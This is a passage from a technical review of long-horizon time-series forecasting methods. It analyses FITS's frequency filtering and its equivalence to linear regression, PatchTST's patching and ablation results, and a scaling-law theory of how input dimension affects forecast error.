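These results were striking for such a simple model, and Eefsen and colleagues reproduced nearly all of them to within 0.005. The comparison with PatchTST is weaker because it can depend on which PatchTST results are used. Xu and colleagues reran the competing models after fixing a long-standing bug in the shared evaluation code, probably the one Ait Yahia and colleagues describe, which dropped the last batch of test data. On ETTh2 with T = 336, PatchTST's published MSE was 0.329, and the rerun gave 0.367. FITS scored 0.354, which beats the rerun figure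 but not the published one. The rerun figure is fairer, but later papers have often copied the old one.

The best FITS scores on the paper's three largest datasets came from models much larger than the "10k parameters" in its subtitle. Eefsen and colleagues list the settings in the official code. For Traffic and Electricity, the cutoff is the tenth harmonic. With L = 720, the filter keeps 320 of the 361 coefficients, removing only about the highest ninth of the frequencies, and the model has between 116,202 and 205,440 complex parameters, depending on the horizon. The Weather model has a separate layer for each of its 21 channels.

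### What raising the cutoff does

Xu and colleagues also reported forecast errors at several cutoffs, mainly on ETTh2. With L = 720, T = 96 and training on the forecast alone, moving the cutoff from the second harmonic to the sixth lowered the MSE by 1.6%, from 0.2756 to 0.2713, but required more than seven times as many parameters. At T = 720, the MSE fell by only 0.6%. Lengthening the window from 90 to 720 hours with the cutoff at the second harmonic reduced the error more, by 6% for T = 96 and 10% for T = 720.

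On ETTh2, the filter removes most of the model and slightly reduces accuracy. If the deleted components had been mostly noise that the layer was overfitting, the error should have been lowest at a low cutoff, but it fell each time the cutoff was raised, up to the sixth harmonic.

The accuracy lost by lowering the cutoff varies a good deal between datasets. The table compares the lowest and highest cutoffs that Xu and colleagues tried for T = 96, with the model again trained on the forecast alone. The rule above gives the fastest cycle that each cutoff lets through.

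| Dataset | L | Fastest cycle kept (hours) | MSE | Change | Complex parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 720 | 3.1 → 1.5 | 0.1454 → 0.1441 | −0.9% | 1,845 → 7,636 per channel |
| ETTh2 | 720 | 10.1 → 3.7 | 0.2756 → 0.2713 | −1.6% | 5,913 → 43,734 |
| ETTh1 | 360 | 8.8 → 3.4 | 0.3965 → 0.3721 | −6.1% | 2,279 → 14,338 |
| Traffic | 720 | 7.1 → 2.3 | 0.4363 → 0.3858 | −11.6% | 12,064 → 116,202 |

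The error on Weather shows no real trend, since it was 0.1503 at an intermediate cutoff, higher than at either end. On Traffic, FITS had an error of 0.436 at the low cutoff, so it would have ranked behind DLinear, at 0.413, instead of ahead of it. Xu and colleagues say that Electricity is sensitive to the cutoff because its several periodicities require high-frequency components. This is in tension with their general remark that the components removed by the filter are typically noise.

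On ETTh1, about two-thirds of the improvement came from the first step, raising the cutoff from the second harmonic to the third, which lowered the MSE from 0.3965 to 0.3806. This step admits the 8-hour harmonic of the daily cycle. It also does so with L = 720, where the MSE fell by a similar amount, from 0.4030 to 0.3867. With L = 90, the extra ten coefficients in the rule extend the "second harmonic" setting to cycles as short as 5.3 hours, so the 8-hour harmonic is already included, and the step barely changed the MSE (0.3912 to 0.3910). This pattern is more consistent with a gain from a predictable harmonic than from noise, although other waves enter at the same step and could also have contributed.

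Because the same harmonic setting means different things at different window lengths, it also affects comparisons between windows. When the window grew from 180 to 360 hours, the error on ETTh1 rose from 0.389 to 0.396 at the second harmonic but fell from 0.381 to 0.372 at the sixth. The longer history was useful, but at the second harmonic it was also filtered more harshly.

### FITS without its filter is linear regression

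Every step between the two normalisations is linear, so FITS is equivalent to a linear map from the window to the forecast. Toner and Darlow (2024) proved in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* that, without the filter, FITS can represent every such map if L is at least T − 2.

The idea is to follow one input frequency at a time. Without the filter, the coefficient $X_j$ adds $\mathrm{Re}(c_nX_j)$ to the output at step n, where

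$$c_n=\sum_{m=0}^{(L+T)/2}a_m\,W_{mj}\,e^{2\pi i mn/(L+T)}$$

Here $W_{mj}$ is the weight from input j to output m, and the $a_m$ are fixed scaling factors. To imitate an arbitrary linear forecaster, FITS must be able to give $c_n$ any value it likes at each of the T forecast steps. That makes T equations for each input frequency, and the layer has (L + T)/2 + 1 weights with which to satisfy them. The equations never conflict as long as there are enough weights, because each row of the system consists of successive powers of a different number (a Vandermonde matrix, which has full rank). There are enough weights when

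$$\frac{L+T}{2}+1\ge T,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad L\ge T-2$$

Toner and Darlow state that all of Xu and colleagues' settings satisfy the condition, but one reported result on ETTh1 does not. The window there was 360 hours even for T = 720, which leaves 541 weights for 720 equations. The equivalence holds elsewhere in the main results and extends to DLinear, whose two linear layers also combine into one. Instance normalisation changes these models only slightly, by forcing the weights behind each forecast value to sum to one and scaling the constant term by the window's standard deviation.

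With the filter, FITS is a regression restricted to the window's k slowest components. Toner and Darlow left the filter out of their analysis because it had reduced accuracy in their initial experiments, and they note that the best settings of Xu and colleagues support this. Their unfiltered results can be roughly compared with those of the cutoff study. With L = 720 and T = 96, unfiltered FITS scored 0.377 on ETTh1 and 0.270 on ETTh2, while the sixth-harmonic version had scored 0.379 and 0.271. These very small gains from removing the rest of the filter could be due to differences in training.

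The equivalence has a practical consequence. Squared error has a single minimum for a linear model, so FITS, DLinear and a plain linear layer should all approach the same solution when they train on the same data. That solution also has a closed form, which requires no gradual training. If the rows of X are the training windows and the rows of Y their outcomes, the best weights are

$$W^*=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

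Toner and Darlow tested this with L = 720 on eight datasets and four horizons. The trained weight matrices on ETTh1 were nearly identical. The closed-form solution forecast better in 23 of the 32 settings, usually by no more than a few thousandths. The gap between FITS and DLinear also closed once both had the same window and normalisation. On Weather at T = 96, both scored 0.142, whereas Xu and colleagues had reported 0.143 for FITS and 0.174 for DLinear. Most of FITS's original lead evidently came from the set-up rather than from working in the frequency domain.

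The closed-form solution has no safeguard against overfitting, yet it did well on Electricity, Traffic and Weather. Toner and Darlow infer that a linear model may have too little capacity for these datasets. If so, its variance on them is already low, and reducing it further with a filter would help little and add some bias.

The small hourly ETT sets were the exception. On ETTh1, FITS had a lower error than closed-form regression at T = 336 (0.432 against 0.445) and at T = 720 (0.428 against 0.460). Toner and Darlow attribute this to an unintended scaling effect. FITS stores its constant term as Fourier coefficients, and the inverse transform shrinks changes to them. Training therefore changes the constant about L times more slowly than it would in an ordinary linear layer, and early in training FITS behaves almost as if it had no constant. This could help on a small dataset, where overfitting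 sets in quickly.

This is plausible, since FITS learned much smaller constants than the other models did. But Toner and Darlow did not test the idea directly by fitting a regression without a constant. The advantage also disappeared without instance normalisation, with FITS scoring 0.506 on ETTh1 at T = 720 and regression scoring 0.491. FITS shows the advantage even without its low-pass filter, so the filter cannot explain it.

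### Later critiques and comparisons

Kim, Hioka and Witbrock (2024), who propose a rival frequency-domain model in *Neural Fourier Modelling*, similarly found that the full spectrum was consistently better than a restricted one. Lower cutoffs on ETTh2, Electricity and Traffic led to "considerable performance drops". Xu and colleagues' own figures show such a drop for Traffic but hardly any for ETTh2. Kim and colleagues also object that FITS stays compact only when a low cutoff happens to suit the data, which the parameter counts above confirm. Without a filter, the parameter count grows quadratically with the window length, not exponentially as they state. Their own model uses about 27,000 parameters at every horizon.

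Eefsen and colleagues looked for datasets on which FITS fails. On weekly counts of influenza-like illness in the United States, its MSE at 24 weeks was 2.497, against 1.319 for PatchTST. On Exchange it lost to simply repeating the last observed value, by 0.087 to 0.081 at 96 days and by 0.951 to 0.823 at 720. They also trained FITS on two share prices, with L = 336 and cutoffs of 10 and 100:

| Series, T = 96 | FITS, cutoff 10 | FITS, cutoff 100 | Repeat last value |
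|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | 0.101 | 0.088 | 0.081 |
| General Dynamics | 1.620 | 1.531 | 1.196 |
| Marathon Oil | 4.101 | 3.963 | 4.465 |

The harsher filter was worse on all three, even though these series have little predictable fast variation. A low-pass filter can reduce forecast accuracy for such series because a single value contains every frequency. Removing the high frequencies blends the latest price with the days before it, which does the same harm as averaging does to a random walk. It also blends the latest price with the start of the window, which the Fourier transform joins to the end.

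FITS also has trouble with long cycles. When Eefsen and colleagues trained it on a wave whose period exceeded the length of the output, the wave's power spread over many indices. The model then learned spurious fast components, which distorted the beginning and end of its output. Xu and colleagues found a related problem on M4, a collection of short yearly, quarterly and monthly series. Windows of only 12 to 36 values contain few frequencies, and FITS performed worse than larger models at all three intervals, though still better than DLinear.

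Adding layers to FITS had little effect on its accuracy. In one variant, Eefsen and colleagues added nonlinear layers that act on the complex coefficients. Over ten training runs on ETTh1 with T = 96, the average error fell from 0.3806 to 0.3692, a small but statistically clear gain. At T = 720, the variant did slightly worse than the original.

FITS remains a common baseline. In one set of averages in *FreqCycle* (2026), it scores 0.383 (lower is better), the same as iTransformer, slightly better than PatchTST (0.387) and worse than TimeMixer (0.365). *FreqFlow* (2025) reuses both FITS's frequency interpolation and its low-pass filter, on the grounds that the discarded components are noise.

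Unlike FITS, *FreqLite* (Baig and Gillani, 2026) keeps the fast components. It splits the window into a slow and a fast band, forecasts each with its own linear layer and adds the results. Baig and Gillani used FITS as a baseline and report that FreqLite was the most accurate of the lightweight models. By Toner and Darlow's reasoning, however, two linear layers on two linearly filtered bands are equivalent to one linear layer on the whole window, so the split cannot produce any forecasts that a plain linear layer with the same normalisation could not. Baig and Gillani describe FreqLite's gains over such a layer as modest. Its advantage over FITS could come from keeping the fast components or from its adjustable instance normalisation.

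Some models are now smaller than FITS without using a low-pass cutoff. Ait Yahia and colleagues describe SparseTSF, which treats the values at each hour of the day as a separate daily series and forecasts all 24 series with the same weights. For L = T = 720, each series has 30 past values and 30 future ones, so the shared layer needs 900 weights. A short smoothing step adds 25 more, for a total of 925 parameters, whereas FITS with a cutoff at the second harmonic needs 10,512 complex ones. Because SparseTSF forecasts each hour of the day separately, it can reproduce a daily pattern of any shape, including the harmonics with periods of 8 hours or less that FITS removes at that cutoff.

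## Patching and the PatchTST model

FITS shortens its input by deleting part of the spectrum, while patching does so by grouping consecutive values into each token. The technique comes from image recognition, where the Vision Transformer processes a picture as a sequence of small patches (*HPMixer*, 2026). The PatchTST model of Nie and colleagues made patching standard in forecasting. The architecture gives little support to some researchers' view that patching, like filtering, succeeds by suppressing noisy detail.

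### From a window to a forecast

To forecast the next 96 hours of the Traffic dataset from the previous 336, PatchTST first splits the data into 862 separate channels and applies instance normalisation to each channel's window.

It then repeats the last value eight times at the end of the window and cuts the result into patches. Each patch holds P = 16 values, and a new one starts every S = 8 values (the stride), so neighbouring patches overlap by half. The number of patches is

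$$N=\left\lfloor\frac{L-P}{S}\right\rfloor+2$$

This gives 40 + 2 = 42 tokens for L = 336 and 62 + 2 = 64 tokens for L = 512, which are the "64 words" in the paper's title.

A linear projection turns each patch $x_n$ into a token $z_n$ with D entries:

$$z_n=W_p\,x_n+w_n$$

All patches share the D × 16 matrix $W_p$. The model learns a separate vector $w_n$ for each position, and these vectors are the only information attention receives about the order of the patches.

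Three identical layers process the tokens. Each layer begins with attention, which computes a query $q_n$, a key $k_n$ and a value $v_n$ from every token by linear maps. The output for token n is a weighted average of all the values:

$$o_n=\sum_{m=1}^{N}a_{nm}v_m,\qquad a_{nm}=\frac{\exp(q_n\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(q_n\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query vector. A patch from Tuesday morning can draw mostly on other mornings if their keys match its query. PatchTST runs 16 such operations ("heads") in parallel and combines their results. A feed-forward network, made of two linear layers with a nonlinear function between them, then transforms each token separately.

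Finally, PatchTST joins the 42 tokens into one long vector, and a linear layer maps that vector to the 96 forecast values. The model then restores the window's mean and scale. With D = 128, the long vector has 5,376 entries and the linear layer has 516,096 weights, more than seven times as many as a plain linear layer from 720 inputs to 96 outputs.

### Patching need not discard anything

The projection is the only step at which patching could lose detail before the Transformer starts work. If D is at least 16 and the columns of $W_p$ are linearly independent, each patch can be recovered exactly from its token:

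$$x_n=(W_p^\top W_p)^{-1}W_p^\top(z_n-w_n)$$

D is 128 by default, but Nie and colleagues reduced it to 16 for three small datasets (ETTh1, ETTh2 and ILI, a weekly record of influenza-like illness) to limit overfitting. The matrix is then square and still has an inverse unless its columns are linearly dependent. Nie and colleagues proposed patching as an alternative to downsampling that keeps a long window without "throwing values" away. *Patch Attention Wisely* (2026) concludes that, because non-overlapping patches only regroup the observations, any loss of forecasting power must come from the model applied afterwards.

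Block averaging is a special case of the same projection, with D = 1 and every weight equal to 1/16. Training could make a wider projection closer to averaging, and later layers could discard the fast variation in the tokens. PatchTST can therefore learn to behave like a low-pass filter, but its architecture doesn't require this.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, tested what trained projections preserve. They sorted patches into four equal classes by roughness, measured as the mean squared difference between neighbouring values, and trained small networks to identify the class from the token alone. On four datasets, the networks classified 93% to 99% of patches correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Roughness depends heavily on fast variation, so the trained projections had kept information about that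 variation. Accuracy was lowest on ETTh1, the only one of the four datasets with D = 16.

Tang and Zhang (2024), in *Unlocking the Power of Patch*, take the opposite view, that patches compress and smooth the data and help to filter out random noise. This is hard to reconcile with a projection that turns 16 numbers into 128, but it can be true when the patch length P is greater than D. With D = 16 and P = 32, for example, each token must lose at least half of the 32 directions in which its patch can vary, though overlapping patches may preserve some of what a single token loses.

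*Zeus* (2026), which introduces a pretrained model, raises another objection. If a series repeats with a period equal to the patch length, all its patches are identical, so attention cannot distinguish them and the Transformer reduces to a feed-forward network. *Zeus* presents this as a failure to capture high-frequency dynamics, but each token contains the complete cycle, and a feed-forward network can copy it into the forecast without attention.

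### Lower cost and a longer past

Because attention compares all pairs of tokens, going from 336 tokens to 42 cuts the comparisons from 112,896 to 1,764, a factor of 64. The rest of the network processes each token once and becomes about eight times cheaper. Nie and colleagues measured these training times with L = 336:

| Dataset | With patches | One value per token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 464 s | 10,040 s | 22 |
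| Electricity | 300 s | 5,730 s | 19 |
| Weather | 156 s | 680 s | 4 |

Reducing computation makes longer windows practical, though it does not improve forecasts by itself. When Nie and colleagues lengthened PatchTST's window from 96 to 336 steps, its MSE at T = 96 fell from 0.477 to 0.367 on Traffic, from 0.174 to 0.130 on Electricity and from 0.178 to 0.152 on Weather. Extending the window to 720 steps reduced the error only slightly more on Traffic (to 0.365) and not at all on Electricity. On ETTh2 with T = 336, it raised the error from 0.331 to 0.375.

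Patching also helps when the window stays the same, so a longer past cannot fully explain its benefit. On Traffic, the patched model's errors were about 8% lower than those of the one-value version in the earlier case study, at both L = 96 and L = 336.

Tuning the patch length does not make up for a window that is too short. *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?* (2026) cut the window to 12 steps, less than one daily cycle, and retuned PatchTST with patches of 2 to 6 values. It also retuned iTransformer, which turns each channel's whole window into one token. Tuning lowered their errors by 3% to 32% on ETTm1, Traffic and Electricity, but a simple baseline that repeats a periodic pattern still beat the best tuned version by at least 12% in every case.

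### The 2022 ablation

Nie and colleagues also trained PatchTST without patching, without channel independence and without either, all with L = 336. These are the MSEs for T = 96:

| Dataset | Neither | Patching only | Channel independence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | out of memory | 0.595 | 0.397 | 0.367 |
| Electricity | 0.205 | 0.196 | 0.136 | 0.130 |
| Weather | 0.177 | 0.168 | 0.164 | 0.152 |
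| ETTh1 | 0.455 | 0.416 | 0.365 | 0.375 |
| ETTh2 | 0.348 | 0.334 | 0.277 | 0.274 |
| ETTm1 | 0.324 | 0.326 | 0.300 | 0.290 |
| ETTm2 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.166 | 0.165 |

Adding patches to a channel-independent model lowered the error by 7.6% on Traffic, 7.3% on Weather and 4.4% on Electricity. Adding channel independence to a patched model lowered it by 38% on Traffic and 34% on Electricity, but only 10% on Weather. On Traffic and Electricity, which have hundreds of channels, most of PatchTST's advantage over earlier Transformers therefore came from treating the channels separately. On ETTh1, patching made the forecasts slightly worse at the two shorter horizons and no better at T = 720.

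The gains on Traffic and Electricity may be somewhat inflated. Training without patches was so slow on these datasets that Nie and colleagues lowered the limit for the ablation from 100 passes through the data to 20. The complete model's errors match those in the main results, so it may have trained under the higher limit. Electricity's results are also uneven, with a gain of 10% at T = 192 and less than 1% at T = 336. The lower limit did not apply to Weather, where the gain at T = 96 was as large as on Traffic.

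As the forecast horizon grew from T = 96 to T = 720, the gain from patching fell from 7.6% to 5.0% on Traffic and from 7.3% to 2.1% on Weather. The absolute gain shrank too. If patching worked mainly by suppressing detail that doesn't help predict the distant future, one would expect it to help more at long horizons.

Instance normalisation also affects the comparison with linear models. Without it, PatchTST's error on Traffic at T = 96 rose from 0.367 to 0.425, above DLinear's 0.410, and PatchTST was also worse than DLinear at the other three horizons. On ETTh2 at T = 720, removing it raised PatchTST's error from 0.379 to 0.688. Nie and colleagues conclude that patching and channel independence account for most of the improvement. This holds against the older Transformers, which PatchTST usually beat even without normalisation. But DLinear is also channel-independent and lacks this normalisation,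 so PatchTST's lead over it on Traffic cannot be attributed to patching alone.

### Local shape

A single value gives little information about the state of a series. Road occupancy may be the same at seven in the morning, when traffic is building up, as at eight in the evening, when it is dying down. A patch shows directly whether occupancy is rising or falling, whereas a model with one value per token has to combine several tokens to detect this.

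Deng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Parsimony or Capability?*, give this idea a mathematical form. Suppose that a series is the sum of two components, such as a slow trend a and a daily cycle b. If two patches differ by Δa in one component and Δb in the other, the squared distance between them is

$$\|\Delta a+\Delta b\|^2=\|\Delta a\|^2+\|\Delta b\|^2+2\,\Delta a\cdot\Delta b$$

For single values, the last term can cancel the other two. For example, if the level is 0.2 higher and the daily cycle is 0.2 lower, the observation is the same. As patches get longer, the components become closer to orthogonal and the last term matters less. A constant shift and a daily wave are exactly orthogonal over 24 hours, but not over 16. Similar patches are then more likely to reflect similar conditions, which attention requires to find relevant parts of the past.

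Kim and Kim looked for the effect inside trained models. They considered the variance and roughness of a 16-step segment, and how evenly its power is spread over frequencies. None of these properties is a linear function of the values, so the final linear layer can use them only if an earlier layer has computed them. Kim and Kim measured how much more accurately a linear classifier could identify these properties from the first layer's output than from its input. The average gain over eight datasets was 26.7 percentage points with patches of 16 values and 13.2 with one value per token. With patches, most of the gain came from the feed-forward network, which can compute such statistics because each token contains the values they depend on. Even with P = 2, the feed-forward network could compute them for the two values in each token.

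This would also explain how PatchTST can outperform DLinear, which uses every value but can only compute weighted sums of them. The results on ETTh1 fit this explanation, since patching did not lower the error there and the first layer made these properties easier to read with single values (11 points) than with patches (4 points). But the same was true on ETTh2, where patching made almost no difference to the error. Kim and Kim also tried erasing each property from the tokens of a trained model to see whether forecasts got worse, but the results were inconclusive. Patching therefore clearly makes local shape easier to extract, but it is not clear that the forecasts improve for this reason.

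### Fewer positions at which to overfit

Patching also restricts what a model can learn. *Patch Attention Wisely* analyses a simplified attention model in which the attention weights do not depend on the input. One head in such a model gives patch n a weight $a_n$ and applies the same weights $v_j$ to the values inside every patch, so the coefficient on value j of patch n is

$$c_{nj}=a_n v_j$$

A 336-step window with 21 non-overlapping patches of 16 steps then needs 21 + 16 = 37 numbers for each forecast value instead of 336. The coefficients must follow the same profile within every patch, up to a scaling factor. With m heads, the model can represent any sum of m coefficient tables of this form, which means any table of rank at most m. One-value tokens impose no restriction, because each $a_n$ can take any value. Patch length therefore affects the balance between bias and variance, and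 an unsuitable length leaves either too many coefficients to estimate or too little flexibility.

PatchTST is less restricted, since its last layer has separate weights for every token. But that layer would have about 4.1 million weights with 336 tokens of width 128, eight times as many as with 42 tokens. If patching helped mainly because fewer weights reduce overfitting, small datasets should gain most. Patching did lower the error on ILI, which has only 966 time steps, from 2.111 to 1.522 at 24 weeks. However, ILI results also vary strongly with the model's settings, and ETTh1, which is also small, gained nothing.

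*CombinationTS* (2026), which tests components of forecasting models in many combinations, suggests a related benefit of patching. On several of the ETT datasets, models with one-value tokens tended to have errors that were higher on average and more variable, though occasionally very low. These models can evidently represent good forecasts but arrive at them less reliably.

### Choosing the patch length

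Nie and colleagues varied the patch length up to 40 values with L = 336, T = 96 and no overlap. The error changed little, and they recommend patch lengths between 8 and 16. Longer patches reduce computation further. A patch of 8 to 16 values covers a third to two-thirds of a day in the hourly datasets, but only 80 to 160 minutes in Weather. The same range works for both, which suggests that PatchTST does not depend on matching the patch length to a cycle.

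Tang and Zhang found that the error was more sensitive to patch length on ETTh2 with T = 720. As patches grew, the error first fell and then either levelled off or rose again. The best patch length increased with the window. It also increased with token width, which they attribute to excessive compression when too many values share one narrow token. This explanation agrees with the condition that D be at least P.

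Overlap between patches seems to matter less. According to *HPMixer*, overlapping patches preserve information across patch boundaries, but its model uses non-overlapping patches for efficiency. Some later models vary the patch length within a window, and *Adaptive Patching Is Harder Than It Looks For Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) examines whether this improves on carefully tuned uniform patches enough to justify the added overhead.

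Patches are also useful in pretraining, where a model learns by filling in hidden parts of a series. A single hidden value is easy to guess from its neighbours, so Nie and colleagues hid 40% of the patches. With L = 512, pretraining followed by further training on the forecasting task lowered the error on Traffic at T = 96 from 0.360 to 0.352. The ability to fill in patches does not fully transfer to isolated points. According to *Zeus*, the pretrained model MOMENT does over 20% worse at filling in missing points than missing patches, although isolated points should be easier.

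### Patches without attention

PatchTST forecasts almost as accurately when it is trained without attention, which suggests that patching does more than reduce the computation attention needs or give it more informative inputs. Kim and Kim trained the model with the attention output fixed at zero, so that only the final linear layer combined information from different tokens. With L = 336 and T = 96, the average MSE over eight datasets rose by 2.0%, from 0.2305 to 0.2352. Switching off attention in models already trained with it raised the error by 14.4%, so those models do rely on it.

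Removing attention hurt accuracy less than removing patches had in 2022. On Traffic, the error was 0.386 without attention and 0.397 without patches. On Weather, it was 0.157 and 0.164. The errors were nearly equal on Electricity (0.135 and 0.136), and on ETTh1 the model without patches did better. Different research groups ran the two experiments, but the errors of their complete models differ by at most 0.001 on all of these datasets.

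Tang and Zhang had already argued that patches, not attention, explain the success of these Transformers. Their own model, PatchMLP, uses patches and fully connected layers without attention, and it had the lowest errors on all eight datasets they tried. This result is weaker evidence than Kim and Kim's experiment because PatchMLP also combines several patch lengths, exchanges information between channels and smooths its tokens with a moving average, any of which could have produced the improvement.

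The simple design also remains competitive with much larger models. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (Tan, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) examined three forecasters built around pretrained language models. Removing the language model, or replacing it with a basic attention layer, did not make the forecasts worse and usually improved them. Simple combinations of patching and attention performed about as well as the original forecasters.

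### Decomposition as a substitute

Deng and colleagues accept that patches help separate the components of a series but consider them wasteful. They argue that grouping values obscures when each one occurred, so patch-based models need wide tokens to encode that information again. The number of weights then grows roughly with D × L × T.

The SSCNN model separates the components explicitly and keeps every time step. It first subtracts the window's mean, which it treats as the long-term component. It then estimates a seasonal component by averaging values from the same point in each cycle, with a learned weight for each cycle. It estimates a short-term component from the most recent values. For Electricity and Traffic, it adds a component shared by similar channels. The complete model has about 25,000 parameters on those two datasets and about 5,000 on the others.

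SSCNN had lower average errors than PatchTST on all seven datasets, over horizons from 3 to 336 steps. Its error was 0.118 against PatchTST's 0.125 on Electricity, 0.338 against 0.349 on Traffic, and 0.139 against 0.153 on Weather. SSCNN's shared component may explain part of the improvement on Electricity and Traffic, but the model did not use it on the other five datasets. Patches are therefore not essential for accurate forecasts. However, SSCNN must be given the cycle length, and accuracy dropped significantly when Deng and colleagues set it to a value other than 24 hours. Decomposition reduces the number of parameters, but SSCNN processes the full sequence at every layer, so it lacks the computational savings of patching and needs more computation than iTransformer.

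Like PatchTST, SSCNN organises fast variation instead of removing it. It extracts slow and seasonal components and keeps the remainder, and its seasonal component can have any shape that repeats every cycle, including sharp peaks.

### PatchTST in recent comparisons

PatchTST is no longer the most accurate model on the standard benchmarks, but it remains close. *TimeFilter* (2025) compares eleven models, and PatchTST came sixth on Weather with an average MSE of 0.226. TimeFilter had the lowest, 0.216, and DLinear scored 0.242. The table lists L = 96 for all the competing models, yet PatchTST's errors at T = 192 and T = 336 are identical to those that Nie and colleagues published for L = 512. Their errors for L = 96 were much higher (0.278 instead of 0.245 at T = 336). PatchTST's rank therefore depends partly on which window a paper uses for it, as in the comparisons with TimeMixer described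 earlier.

Researchers still use PatchTST as a reference. *TSFLab* (2026), a workbench on which AI agents do forecasting research, includes it in its library and lists it as suited to long windows, long horizons and weakly correlated channels. It suits long windows because patching reduces computation enough to process several hundred steps at full resolution, and it suits weakly correlated channels because it processes each channel independently.

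## A theory of when removing detail lowers error

Thinning the input window lowers error in some experiments and raises it in others. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting*, propose a theory that would explain both outcomes. They mainly study why a longer look-back window improves some forecasts and worsens others. They argue that each independent feature of the past gives a model more to use but also more to learn, so the best number of features grows with the amount of training data. An appendix applies the same reasoning to patching, low-pass filtering and downsampling, assuming that high-frequency features matter least.

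In this section, d is a number of directions rather than a downsampling factor, D is the number of training samples, and N is the number of regions into which a model divides its input space.

### Intrinsic dimension and the power law

A window of L values is a point in a space with L dimensions, but the windows of a real series do not fill that space evenly. Suppose a series repeats one daily shape, and only its level and amplitude differ from window to window. Two numbers then describe any window that starts at midnight, whether it holds 24 values or 480. The intrinsic dimension d is the number of independent directions in which windows vary, here two. In real series d grows with L, and Shi and colleagues argue that the growth is roughly proportional because each new stretch of time adds variation that the earlier values did not determine.

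Some directions matter more than others. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which windows vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Shi and colleagues assume that the variance $\lambda_i$ along the i-th direction follows a power law:

$$\lambda_i\approx\lambda_0\,i^{-\alpha}$$

With α = 2, the tenth direction has a hundredth of the variance of the first. A larger α means a steeper decline.

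Much of the argument depends on two further assumptions. The first is that a shorter window reveals the leading d directions and hides the weaker ones. The second is that if the window changes by some amount, the best possible forecast changes by at most K₁ times that amount. Without this limit, a direction with small variance could still have a large effect on the forecast.

Shi and colleagues tested the power law by running principal component analysis on windows of 2,000 steps, separately for each channel and after instance normalisation. The component variances declined approximately as a power law, with α below 2 in all their experiments. However, the tail of these curves is estimated from little independent data. The ETTh1 training period, for example, has 8,545 hours, enough for only four non-overlapping 2,000-step windows per channel.

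The variances of the principal components fell faster in Exchange than in ETTh1, so the theory implies a shorter best window for Exchange. A linear model trained on all of Exchange did best with fewer than 30 past values. On ETTh1 it did best with more than 300, although it had only about a sixth as much training data. This agrees with the theory, but it has a simpler explanation. Exchange rates behave roughly like a random walk, so a short window would be best whatever the principal components looked like.

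For a nonlinear case, Shi and colleagues analysed the internal features of iTransformer. A statistical test did not reject the power law on any dataset (p > 0.05), but this is weak support because a test can also fail to reject a wrong law. The features for Exchange visibly departed from the power law, which Shi and colleagues attribute to insufficient training. A network trained on eight datasets together gave a closer fit, though only beyond the first few components.

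### Where the loss comes from

With plenty of data, the loss has three parts that depend on d, in addition to noise that no forecaster could predict. The first comes from the directions that the window does not reveal. Their total variance is approximately

$$\sum_{i>d}\lambda_i\approx\int_d^{\infty}\lambda_0\,x^{-\alpha}\,dx=\frac{\lambda_0}{(\alpha-1)\,d^{\alpha-1}}$$

provided that α is greater than 1. Because the forecast can amplify a change in the window by at most K₁, hiding these directions adds at most K₁² times this variance to the squared error. Shi and colleagues also multiply by 1 − η, where η is the share of noise in the system. Writing A for $K_1^2(1-\eta)\lambda_0$, the first part is $A/\big((\alpha-1)d^{\alpha-1}\big)$.

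The second part comes from the model's limited size. Shi and colleagues treat a neural network as dividing the input space into N regions and fitting a separate linear forecast in each, which leaves an error wherever the true relationship curves. In a d-dimensional unit cube, each region has sides of about $N^{-1/d}$. The error of a linear fit grows with the square of the region's width, so the squared error grows with the fourth power of the width and scales as $N^{-4/d}$. With 10,000 regions, the sides are 0.1 long in four dimensions but 0.91 long in 100 dimensions, where dividing the space helps far less.

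The third part is estimation error. Each region contains about D/N samples, from which the model must estimate d coefficients for every forecast value. If V is the variance of the noise in the outcomes, standard regression theory gives an added squared error of V·d/(D/N), or V·N·d/D. A weak direction adds as much error as a strong one, because the model estimates its coefficient less accurately but multiplies it by proportionally smaller inputs.

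Adding the three parts gives

$$\text{loss}(d)\approx\frac{K_2^2\,d^2N^{-4/d}}{4\pi^2}+\frac{A}{(\alpha-1)\,d^{\alpha-1}}+\frac{N d}{D}\,V$$

where K₂ limits how sharply the true relationship can curve. The middle term falls as d grows, while the other two rise.

The first and second terms were derived as upper bounds, but the final formula treats them as approximate values, so the d that minimises the formula need not minimise the loss. The terms also rest on different assumptions about the data. The model-size term assumes that windows are spread evenly through a cube, whereas the term for unseen directions assumes that most directions have very little variance.

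### How the best dimension grows with data

When estimation error is the main cost of a larger d, the best value is where the next direction would reduce the loss by exactly as much as it adds in estimation error:

$$A\,d^{-\alpha}=\frac{N}{D}V,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d^*=\left(\frac{A D}{N V}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With sixteen times as much data, the best d is four times as large if α = 2 and more than six times as large if α = 1.5. A more complex model (larger N) makes the best d smaller because it leaves fewer samples for each region. Shi and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, but they observed it with ModernTCN, a convolutional network.

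The theory also explains some of the success of channel-independent models. These models treat the 862 sensors in the Traffic dataset as separate examples, which multiplies D by 862. If α = 2 and the sensors were independent, this would raise the best d about 29-fold. Nearby roads have similar traffic, so the actual increase must be smaller.

If model size is the main limit, the best d does not depend on D and grows slowly with N, roughly as ln N/ln ln N. Shi and colleagues give a faster rate, $(\ln N)^{1+1/\alpha}$, because they solve for 4 ln N/(αd) and mistakenly report it as d. Their conclusion that the best d changes slowly with N still holds. It is less certain that a best d must exist. They show that, with unlimited training data, a model that divided the space in the best way, with regions suited to where the data lie, would keep improving as d grew. Since their experiments always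 found a best window length, they suggest that real networks do not find such a division.

With scarce data, a large model memorises its samples. Shi and colleagues treat it as forecasting from the nearest training example, and the loss becomes

$$\text{loss}(d)\approx\frac{A}{(\alpha-1)\,d^{\alpha-1}}+\frac{K_1^2}{4\pi}\,d\,D^{-2/d}$$

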